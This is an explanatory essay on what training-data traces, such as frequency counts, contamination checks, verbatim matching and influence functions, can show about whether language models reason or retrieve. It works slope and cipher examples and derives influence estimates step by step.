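# What training data can and cannot show about whether language models reason

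## The dispute over reasoning, and why both sides look to training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They now write software and solve research problems in mathematics, and people disagree about how they do it. Some hold that the models reason, meaning that they have learned general methods and apply them to new problems. Others hold that the models only match patterns, reassembling pieces of their training text, and that the result looks like reasoning because people who reasoned wrote that text.

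Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps, each of which follows from the ones before. The article also describes the conflicting evidence that has kept the dispute going. A team at Apple reported that the accuracy of "reasoning" models collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions. But such models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in one attempt.

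A language model might be asked for the slope of the straight line through the points (2, 3) and (6, 11). Slope is the change in height divided by the change in horizontal position, so the answer is (11 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 8/4 = 2. A model that outputs 2 may have done this calculation, or it may have reproduced the answer from a web page with the same exercise. Nobody can tell which from the answer alone, so both camps look to the training data to find out what the model could have drawn on.

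### How developers train a model

Training starts with pretraining, the longest stage. Developers collect an enormous body of text, including much of the public web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly it did: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, and certainty gives zero. Over a text of T tokens the average loss is

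L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss.

Suppose the training text contains the line "(11 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 2". The model can lower its loss on that line by memorizing it or by learning to subtract and divide, and the loss on that line doesn't show which it did. Learning the arithmetic also lowers the loss on every similar line with other numbers, but the loss formula doesn't require it. Højer (2025) makes this a main argument for the pattern-matching view in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. Højer argues that training pushes the model towards the distribution of tokens in its data and never enforces logical consistency, so any consistency the model shows is a regularity it picked up from the data. Højer also finds that standard definitions of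 reasoning fit such systems badly, which leaves open whether data could settle the dispute under any definition.

In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good replies, then train it towards replies that people prefer. Models sold as "reasoning models" go through a further stage. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), which argues against treating these models' working as thought, describes this stage as follows. The model receives a question, generates a long run of intermediate tokens (the "chain of thought") and ends with a marked answer. A separate program checks the answer. The training algorithm then makes sequences that end in correct answers more likely and the others less likely. Because the program checks only the answer, a muddled derivation that ends in the right number receives the same reward as a sound one.

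*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) treats this regimen as the main break with earlier models, because the newer stages aim to teach reasoning explicitly and next-word prediction did not. The regimen also makes an answer's origins harder to trace, because a reasoning model learned partly from its own attempts at synthetic problems, which a search of the pretraining text will not find.

### Why the held-out test stopped being enough

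Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The usual safeguard against memorization was to keep the test questions out of the training data. A program that only stores the answers to a thousand slope exercises will score perfectly on those but fail on a hundred new ones, so a good score on new exercises showed that a model had learned something more general.

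Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that, with web-scale training, developers can no longer reasonably separate benchmarks from the trillions of tokens in the training data, because many benchmarks are on the same web. Test questions, their answers or close equivalents end up in the training data, a problem known as contamination. Deleting exact copies does not solve it, since reworded questions can escape a search for matching strings and still raise scores.

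A test can mislead even when none of its items appear in the training data. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how BERT, a Google model from 2018, came close to human performance on a test of argument comprehension. In one item, the argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model had to choose whether the statement that grand theft auto is a felony, or the statement that it is not, fitted the argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice, whatever the argument was about. When they altered the dataset to remove this cue, BERT did no better than random guessing.

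Mitchell and Krakauer go further and suggest that, for large enough models, any test may contain statistical cues that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. Test scores cannot refute a suspicion this broad, but it is a good reason to look for another kind of evidence.

Current models show the same problem. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days later. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred human adults averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions.

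The team then looked for signs of memorization by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest word for word. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they had memorized, but also more likely to get the altered versions of those riddles wrong. That is hard to explain without some retrieval. However, the models ran without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to most of the altered riddles, so the result does not describe everything 2026 models can do.

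### Who holds what

In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 480 language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", with 51% agreeing and 49% disagreeing. Views vary more than this split suggests, and *Understanding Understanding* (2024) places most researchers between outright dismissal and belief, with varying degrees of scepticism.

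Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), are at the dismissive end of the dispute. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I between expressions e and communicative intents i, the things speakers want to get across, and understanding as recovering i from e. Text is only form, marks on a page. They therefore argue that a system trained on text alone cannot learn which intents go with which expressions, however much text it receives.

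Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns to predict one English speaker's messages, and then impersonates that speaker to the other. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot help because it has never connected a word with a thing. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear question.

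Today's chatbots handle such requests sensibly. This weakens the example more than the argument, because the argument covers only systems trained purely to predict strings. Bender and Koller granted that richer data, such as computer code with unit tests, could carry some meaning if the learner can interpret the tests. Unit tests pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give. Post-training against an answer checker provides roughly similar information, so their conclusion does not directly apply to current models.

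The position got its slogan from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities learned from its training data, with no reference to meaning. It also claims, based on experiments like the one with BERT, that large models "cheat" their way through tests of understanding.

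Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that language models do "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing and matching as it goes. In his account, this explains both its apparent creativity and its fabrications. Kambhampati compares judging whether a model reasons to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear the question had to think, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate studied lists of interview questions.

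To separate planning from retrieval, Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a standard set of planning problems, and it solved about 30% of them. They then disguised the names of the actions and objects without changing the logic. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, while ordinary planning software could still solve the problems. The drop shows that GPT-4 depended on familiar words, but not that it was copying stored plans, since a half-learned method tied to the usual vocabulary would fail in the same way.

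Kambhampati's more recent position is narrower. He and his colleagues accept that models do better when they generate intermediate tokens, and they describe post-training as building the checker's signal into the model. But they dispute that those tokens lead to the answer in any logical way.

Some researchers credit models with more. After conversations with Google's LaMDA, Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts", a 
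remark quoted by Mitchell and Krakauer. Sébastien Bubeck, lead author of the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", defended the hopeful side in a public debate with Emily Bender, described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). Neither view is based on a search of the training data.

Ruis and colleagues estimated which pretraining documents influenced two models' answers to simple mathematics questions. They concluded that the models drew more on documents that demonstrate a procedure than on documents that contain the answer. They claim only that models can, in principle, produce reasoning this way, and they add that models also retrieve answers that appear often enough in training.

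### Three hypotheses about one answer

"Do language models reason?" is too vague to test. It can be tested if it is narrowed to which of several distinct processes a model used to produce a particular answer, such as the 2 in the slope exercise.

**Retrieval** means producing an answer by reproducing or lightly editing one stored from training. On this account, the training text contained this exercise with its solution, perhaps with the points labelled differently, and the model outputs the stored 2. If we change the second point to (6, 1137), a combination that probably appears on no web page, the model has no stored answer to reproduce.

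**Shallow generalization** is improvement on new items of the same test but not on related tests. Suppose that every line in a slope benchmark rises. A model could learn to subtract the smaller y-coordinate from the larger, do the same with the x-coordinates, and divide the first result by the second. This method gives 2 for the example and the right answer for every other item in the benchmark, including items held out of training. But the line through (2, 11) and (6, 3) falls, so its slope is −2, and the method still gives 2. BERT's reliance on "not" was a shortcut of this kind.

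A **transferable procedure** is a learned method that works on new problems, including ones that look different from those it was learned from. Here the model has learned to compute (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). It gets the falling line right. It can also work out how fast a tank fills if it holds 3 litres after two minutes and 11 litres after six, though the question never mentions a line. Such a method might come from documents like two that Ruis and colleagues found influential for slope questions. One was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line and treats vertical lines separately. The other was a multiple-choice question about the formula, written with letters instead of numbers.

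Retrieval in this sense means recalling a stored answer. A model that remembers only the formula still has to calculate the answer, as a student in an examination would. A model can also combine the two within a single answer. For example, it might apply the formula to new points but recall 8/4 = 2 as a memorized fact. The same model can retrieve one answer and calculate the next.

The hypotheses predict different things about the training data. If the model retrieved its answer, a few documents containing that answer should have a large influence. Ruis and colleagues reason that if it applied a procedure, many documents should each have a small influence, and the same ones should influence its answers to slope questions with quite different numbers. A shortcut is harder to recognize from training data because it can also draw on many documents. It is easiest to detect when the form of the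 problem changes.

### Whether a procedure amounts to understanding

Someone could accept that a model has a transferable procedure for slopes and still ask whether it understands what a slope is. Even if the model solved every slope problem, a follower of Bender and Koller could object that it has never connected the word "steep" with a hill. More slope problems would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what understanding requires.

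Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it is a category error to talk of understanding in these systems, and whether correlations on a large enough scale might become a new, nonhuman form of understanding. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* separates reasoning from understanding. Its title attributes reasoning to models, but its text denies that they understand or know in the philosophically demanding sense. The results of 2026 have not settled the question. On November 20, Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. De Toffoli and Duede then argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give human beings insight and that this one had not. Their standard concerns what people understand, so a machine could fail it regardless of how it reached its result.

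### The kinds of trace

Training data can help to decide among retrieval, shallow generalization and a transferable procedure. A training data trace is any evidence that links a model's output to particular material it was trained on. Each kind answers its own question:

- **Counts:** how common was the material? Researchers count how often slope exercises, or particular numbers, occur in the training text and compare this with the model's accuracy.
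- **Influence estimates:** what influenced the output? Researchers estimate how much each document raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer.
- **Counterfactual memorization:** what happens without it? Researchers compare models trained with a given exercise and models trained without it.
- **Contamination checks:** was the test seen? Researchers look for the benchmark's questions, or reworded versions of them, in the training data.
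- **Exposure effects:** how much did seeing it matter? Researchers put test questions into training on purpose and measure the change in the score.

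## Counting: do models do better on what was common in their training data?

The simplest way to look for traces of training data is to test whether a model is more accurate on material that is more common in its training corpus. A model with a general method for multiplying should do about as well with 23 as with 24, regardless of how often each number appears on the web.

### Common and rare numbers

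Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, ran this test on three models from the research group EleutherAI, the largest of which, GPT-J-6B, has six billion parameters. The models' training corpus, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public, so the team could count the numbers in it. They asked for sums and products such as 23 × 18, with the first number below 100 and the second between 1 and 50, and put a few solved examples in the prompt. They then ranked the first numbers by frequency and computed a performance gap:

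Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

Given two solved examples, GPT-J answered 35.9% of the multiplication questions correctly, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points between common and rare numbers. On addition it scored 88.2%, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers occurred in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

Frequency is hard to separate from difficulty. Small and round numbers are common in text, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 83, whatever the method. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that they may have missed such confounders. But difficulty probably doesn't explain everything, since accuracy differed by more than 20 points between the neighbouring numbers 23 and 24.

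### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, kept the difficulty closer to constant. One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers. Decoding it is mechanical, so accuracy should not depend on the hidden sentence. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

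The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), also varied the task. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common shifts in a large web corpus. On every other shift it scored below 3%. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, but its accuracy also spiked at 13. The pattern extended beyond ciphers. GPT-4 was much better at computing (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, than (7/5)x + 31, which is not a standard conversion.

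This evidence is less direct than the counts in the Pile. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data, so the team used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely each sentence was, and public web text to estimate how common each task was.

McCoy and colleagues explain the sentence effect with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output).

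The first factor is how well the coded message fits a candidate answer, and the second is how likely that answer is as a piece of text. Perfect decoding makes the first factor zero for every wrong answer, so the second affects the result only when decoding is imperfect. In one test the correct answer was that some names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 replied that they "were changed". In rot-13 the two words differ by one letter (punagrq and punatrq). Suppose a model's decoding favours "chanted" by 10 to 1, but "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence. The model will then prefer "changed" by 5 to 1. If its decoding favoured "chanted" by 1,000 to 1, it would prefer "chanted" by 20 to 1, even with the same bias towards likely text.

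In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the team repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller. But the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%.

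Such scores leave almost no room for a difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was again clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more intermediate tokens on second-letter acronyms, the rare version, than on first-letter ones, even though its accuracy was nearly identical.

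### Counting pairs of phrases

Counting single numbers or whole tasks is crude. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) introduces a count that applies to many kinds of question. The method pairs n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in a question with related n-grams in its answer.

1. Take a set of questions with their correct answers, and list every pairing of an n-gram from a question with an n-gram from its answer.
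2. Use a separate model to score how close the two are in meaning, and keep the pairs above a threshold. In a trivia question, "wrote Pride and Prejudice" and "Jane Austen" might form such a pair.
3. Search the training corpus for documents that contain both members of a pair. For a question phrase a and an answer phrase b, estimate P(b | a) = C(a, b)/C(a), where C counts occurrences in the corpus.
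4. Record the probability that the language model gives to b when it appears in the correct answer to the test question.
5. Rank all the pairs by the corpus estimate and again by the model's probability, and compute the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's ρ).

Wang and colleagues call this correlation distributional memorization. It is high when the model assigns higher probability to answers that appear more often with their questions in the corpus. It can be high even if the model doesn't reproduce any passage word for word.

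The study applied the measure to the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were also trained on the Pile. The correlation was highest for TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where it exceeded 0.35 for three-token phrases and grew with model size. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the correlation fell as the models grew, and it was generally weaker for subjects that need calculation or logic than for those that need recall.

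Translation gave the most informative result. Larger models translated better into and out of languages whose phrase pairs were common in the Pile, which looks like the frequency effect in arithmetic. But estimates from the corpus did not correlate significantly with the models' probabilities, and larger models produced more phrase pairs that appeared in no training document. Additional relevant data apparently improved the models' translations without making them repeat pairs from that data.

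The result for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, deserves less weight. Wang and colleagues found no significant memorization and concluded that generalization drives improvement on such problems. But the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of them, so there was hardly any successful reasoning to explain. The paper also treats generalization as the opposite of memorization, so a model that assigned probabilities at random would count as generalizing, because its probabilities would not correlate with the corpus.

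The strong effect on trivia is also weak evidence against reasoning. Nobody can work out who wrote a novel from the question alone, so a model can answer only if it has stored the fact.

### Rewording the test, and searching for exact matches

Another approach is to reword a question without changing its meaning. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) scored test items by how often their seven-token sequences occurred in the training corpora of four open models with one to seven billion parameters. The models did better on items with more common wording, by up to 20 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. The researchers then replaced nouns and verbs with dictionary synonyms, which are usually rarer. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, OLMo 7B's accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. Across the four models, accuracy fell by 16% to 28% of its original level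 on three tests of meaning and world knowledge, and by 7% to 16% on tests of grammar.

This is closer to an experiment than a plain count is, because it compares each item with a reworded version of itself. Its weak point is the synonyms. A language model acting as judge found the meaning unchanged in about 95% of a sample, but a sentence can keep its meaning and still become awkward, and awkward sentences are harder to process for reasons other than corpus frequency. Ruzzetti and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorized the items. How readily a model could complete an item word for word from its first half did not predict whether it answered correctly, so the popularity effect doesn't seem to come from retrieving stored test questions.

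OLMoTrace, built at the Allen Institute for AI, finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its trillions of training tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It uses infini-gram, a search engine for n-grams of any length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the steps. The program splits the output into tokens and, starting from each word, looks up the longest string that also occurs in the training corpus. It then trims the matches to whole words and discards any that lie inside a longer match. In a short biography of Celine Dion, for instance, it matches "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" to training text.

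A match proves only that the corpus contains the string. The same words may occur on thousands of pages, so the model may have got them from a different document, and the matching one may have made no difference. A worked solution to a slope exercise, for example, will contain stock phrases that match many documents, but those matches don't show how the model got the number.

The absence of a match is weaker evidence still. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on passages of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method on passages longer than 15, because each new name broke the match and left fragments that many documents share. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, traced more than 26,000 answers to moral dilemmas in six languages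 and found a verbatim overlap of only about 3%. They conclude that the model abstracts from its training text rather than copying it. The result rules out wholesale copying, but a model that paraphrased arguments from its training text would also show little verbatim overlap.

### What a frequency effect counts against

Razeghi and colleagues assume that a model which has learned to reason should not do significantly worse on less frequent terms. That is true of a pocket calculator, which applies the same circuit to every number, but not of a system that learned a procedure from examples and makes occasional mistakes in carrying it out, because more practice would make it more reliable.

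Small differences in reliability at each step can also produce large gaps in accuracy. Suppose that multiplying two numbers takes eight steps, and that a model gets each step right 98% of the time with familiar numbers and 90% of the time with unfamiliar ones. It will answer 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of the familiar problems correctly and 0.90⁸ ≈ 43% of the unfamiliar ones. The gap is 42 points, although the model follows the same method in both cases. A frequency effect is therefore evidence against a procedure that works equally well on every input, but not against one that is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, and we can't tell which hypothesis is right from the size of the effect alone.

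GPT-4's accuracy dropped abruptly, from 50% or more on common shifts to under 3% on rare ones, and on some rare shifts the model produced famous quotations, including "To be or not to be". A general method for shifting letters, even an unpracticed one, should have done better. When answering directly, GPT-4 seems to have had separate skills for a few familiar ciphers. But prompting it to work step by step raised its accuracy substantially, so the finding does not show that it lacked a general method under all conditions.

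Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, changed the training data instead of relying on correlations. They trained small models (163 million parameters) to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country they had seen more often, which in this example is France, the wrong answer. Next, they favoured the country in a particular position in the question, either first or last. With enough examples of the task, they finally learned to choose by area.

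When the team evened out how often each country appeared in the training data, the models' early preference for common names weakened, and they learned to compare areas correctly sooner. The countries' areas had not changed, so the difficulty of the comparisons cannot explain the difference, though selecting different documents may have changed other features of the text. Late in training on ordinary, uneven data, the models used a largely correct method but were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

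### What finding no effect would show

Razeghi and colleagues suggest that a zero gap might be necessary for a claim of reasoning but not sufficient. The imperfect procedure shows that it isn't necessary. Their data suggest why it isn't sufficient. Given eight solved examples, GPT-J converted decades to years with 99.6% accuracy and no gap, but the task only requires adding a zero to the end of a number. They also say that they may have counted the wrong thing.

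The models that Chan and colleagues trained are a clearer example. A model that always picks the first country named will show no frequency effect, even though it isn't comparing areas. Reversing the order of the names reveals this shortcut, which a count of names cannot detect.

A test may also show no effect only because it was too easy. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting task on which six models averaged 80.3% without extended reasoning and 99.3% with it. Two Claude models made no errors in 500 attempts under either setting, and the paper rightly calls them untestable rather than unaffected by reasoning. Likewise, if a model makes no errors on either common or rare items, the test can't show whether frequency affects its accuracy.

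### Has the effect shrunk?

GPT-4 did much better on common tasks than on rare ones. By late 2024, this difference had mostly disappeared in o1-preview on easy tasks, and it returned only when the tasks became harder. The advantage of likely answers over unlikely ones was more persistent. It seems that nobody has published a repeat of these tests on the frontier models of 2025 and 2026, which make far fewer errors on such exercises and would need harder ones.

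The newer measurements come from open models, because counting requires access to the training corpus. Chan and colleagues tracked the OLMo-2 family through training and found that frequency dominated the earliest available checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model in 15 of 18 versions of their comparison task. On country area, the models with one and seven billion parameters never overcame the preference for a position. The 13-billion model learned to compare correctly after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. Size helped models overcome the frequency shortcut on this task, but the team could not rebalance the data at that scale, so the causal evidence is limited to the small models.

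## How influence functions trace an answer to documents, and how far to trust them

Counts show how common some material was, but not whether it affected a particular answer. The direct way to find out is to delete a document, retrain the model, and see how the probability of the answer changes. Testing every document in a corpus of a billion would take a billion training runs, so researchers estimate the change without retraining. Their main tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and machine-learning researchers took up in 2017.

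### From a document's weight to an answer's probability

Start with a model that has a single parameter, θ. Let Lᵢ(θ) be its loss on document i. Training finds the value θ* that minimizes the average loss over n documents,

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ Lᵢ(θ).

If one document, k, gets a small extra weight ε, training minimizes J(θ) + εLₖ(θ). Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training, and setting it to −1/n cancels the document's share of the average, which amounts to removing the document.

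At a minimum the slope is zero, so the best θ for a given ε satisfies

J′(θ) + εLₖ′(θ) = 0.

As ε changes, the best θ has to move to keep this equation true. Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

J″(θ\*) · dθ/dε + Lₖ′(θ\*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −Lₖ′(θ\*) / J″(θ\*).

The numerator is the document's pull on the parameter. The denominator is the curvature of the average loss over all the data, which is large when a small change to the parameter would sharply raise that loss.

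Suppose the "documents" are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the model estimates their mean. With a loss of ½(θ − x)² on each number x, the average loss is lowest at the mean, θ* = 5. At θ*, the slope of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and the curvature is 1, so dθ/dε = 4, where ε is the extra weight given to the loss on 9. Removing the 9 means setting ε to −1/3, so the influence estimate is a shift of −4/3, or about −1.33. But the mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so the true shift is −2.

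The estimate falls short because it assumes that θ keeps moving at its initial rate of 4 until the 9 is gone. The best θ is (5 + 9ε)/(1 + ε), and its rate of change rises from 4 to 9 as the 9 is removed, because the remaining numbers constrain the parameter less as the total weight shrinks. For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true shift, which is two-thirds here and practically all of it for a million numbers. This error therefore matters little when removing one document from a huge corpus, but a great deal when removing a third of the corpus.

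The last step is to estimate how the change in the parameter affects the output. Suppose the toy model predicts new numbers using a bell curve centred on θ with a standard deviation of 1. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of an 8 is −½(8 − θ)², which has a slope of 3 at θ = 5. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated change of 3 × (−1.33) = −4. The true change is −8, since the log-probability falls from −4.5 to −12.5.

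A language model has billions of parameters, so each slope becomes a gradient (∇), a list with one slope per parameter. The curvature becomes the Hessian, H, a table of second derivatives with an entry for every pair of parameters, and multiplying by its inverse takes the place of dividing. The influence of document k on an answer is then

influence = (∇ log p(answer | question))ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (−∇Lₖ).

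Here −∇Lₖ is the direction in which the parameters would move to make document k more probable, and ∇ log p is the direction that would make the answer more probable. H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can move without raising the loss much on the rest of the training data. The ᵀ means that we multiply matching entries and add the products. A positive score means that a little more weight on the document would raise the probability of the answer. Dividing the score by n gives the estimated drop in the answer's log-probability if the document were absent.

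### Making the formula affordable

A model with 100 million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries. That matrix is too large to invert, so practical methods replace it with something that takes less computation. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared three such methods, after compressing each gradient with random projections that roughly preserve the products between gradients.

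Gradient similarity, the method that needs the least compute, treats the loss as equally curved in every direction, so its score measures only how closely the document's gradient lines up with the answer's.

TrackStar estimates curvature from the compressed gradients by averaging the product of each gradient with itself over the training texts and the test questions. It then gives less weight to the directions that dominate the questions' gradients as a group, because otherwise a document could score highly just for sharing the questions' format.

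K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stays closest to the original formula. It treats each layer of the network separately and assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients arriving at its outputs. That assumption lets each layer's curvature table be split into two much smaller ones. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and would need a table of 10¹² entries, but the two smaller tables have two million in total. EK-FAC, which Ruis and colleagues used to study reasoning, makes another pass through the data to correct the size of the curvature in each direction. Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked sentences almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97.

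### What neural networks do to the derivation

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, where the slope of the loss is zero, and that the loss curves upward in every direction. The second assumption makes the Hessian "positive definite" and therefore invertible. If the curvature in the toy example were zero, the formula would divide by zero.

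Neither assumption holds for large networks. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that these networks have many equally good solutions, and that developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the standard fix, which is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative curvature, and λI adds a fixed amount of curvature, called damping, in every direction. This makes the calculation solvable but changes the result. In the toy example, a damping of 1 would halve the estimated shift to −0.67.

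Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the repaired formula estimates. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the finished model's parameters, θˢ, and looks for the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σ D(outputs under θ, outputs under θˢ) − εLₖ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The D terms penalize changes in the model's predictions on the training data, −εLₖ pushes up its loss on document k, and the λ term keeps the parameters close to their trained values. The formula therefore estimates how the finished model would change if it had to predict document k less well while otherwise staying much the same. This is different from how the model would have turned out if it had never seen the document. An early document might have affected what the model learned later, and a small adjustment at the end of training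 would not reveal that.

Bae and colleagues then measured the difference by deleting 20 examples, one at a time, from the training data of several networks that classify handwritten digits. For a simple network, the influence estimates correlated at −0.55 with the results of retraining from scratch, but at 0.98 with the redefined quantity. For a deeper one, ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81. The networks were small and the deletions few, but the pattern also held in a two-layer language model, where stopping training early contributed most to the mismatch.

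The derivation also assumes a single training run with a definite outcome. Real runs differ in their starting parameters and in the order of the data. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two examples. One example's influence score was high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. For a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, they compared only their own method with a form of gradient similarity. Over three runs, the relative variation in their method's scores was 64% lower on average. This comparison doesn't show how much EK-FAC scores vary in a model of that size, but a score from one run needs some allowance for chance.

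### Tests on fine-tuned models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on mixtures of examples and checked whether the most influential example for an answer came from the expected category. When half of the examples were harmful, three influence methods traced harmful answers to harmful examples 92.5% to 95% of the time in Llama 2. When only about 8% were harmful, the figure fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the training example, stayed above 97%. The influence methods did well on only one dataset, a set of simple arithmetic problems, where they found the right type of calculation at least 94% of the time.

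Li and colleagues argue that damping overwhelms the estimated curvature in such models, which would reduce the formula to gradient similarity. They also found that changes in parameters poorly predicted changes in behaviour. But in their test, they assume that the most influential example must share the answer's topic. For an answer giving numbered steps for insider trading, one method picked out a numbered list of ways to recycle paper. Li and colleagues count this as an error, although the list may well have influenced the answer's format. They didn't test EK-FAC or any pretraining data.

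Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts so that they would know which documents an attribution method should find. A made-up function, for example, always returned the same made-up value, so the model could have learned that value only from the documents about that function. With one document per fact, EK-FAC found the right one 70% of the time, and it did worse when several documents taught the same fact. Most other gradient methods found fewer than 35% of the right documents. BM25, an ordinary search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, did well throughout because the invented names were unique. Comparing internal representations, which was the best method in Li and colleagues' tests, did badly.

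Part of the problem was the loss. The gradient of the usual loss on a token contains the factor (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact and gives the token that states it a probability of 0.99, that token contributes only a hundredth of what it otherwise would, and the rest of the document outweighs it. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor and scored each document only by its most influential tokens, which greatly improved most methods. They then removed the top-ranked documents from a separate, established benchmark and retrained the model. Accuracy dropped by 30% when they ranked the documents with the standard EK-FAC scores, and by 46% when they used the improved scores.

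If a model has memorized an answer, giving slightly more weight to the document that contains it would change little, even though a model that never saw the document might not know the answer at all. Standard influence scores can therefore understate the importance of the documents that would show retrieval, so failing to find an influential document containing the answer is weak evidence that the model worked the answer out.

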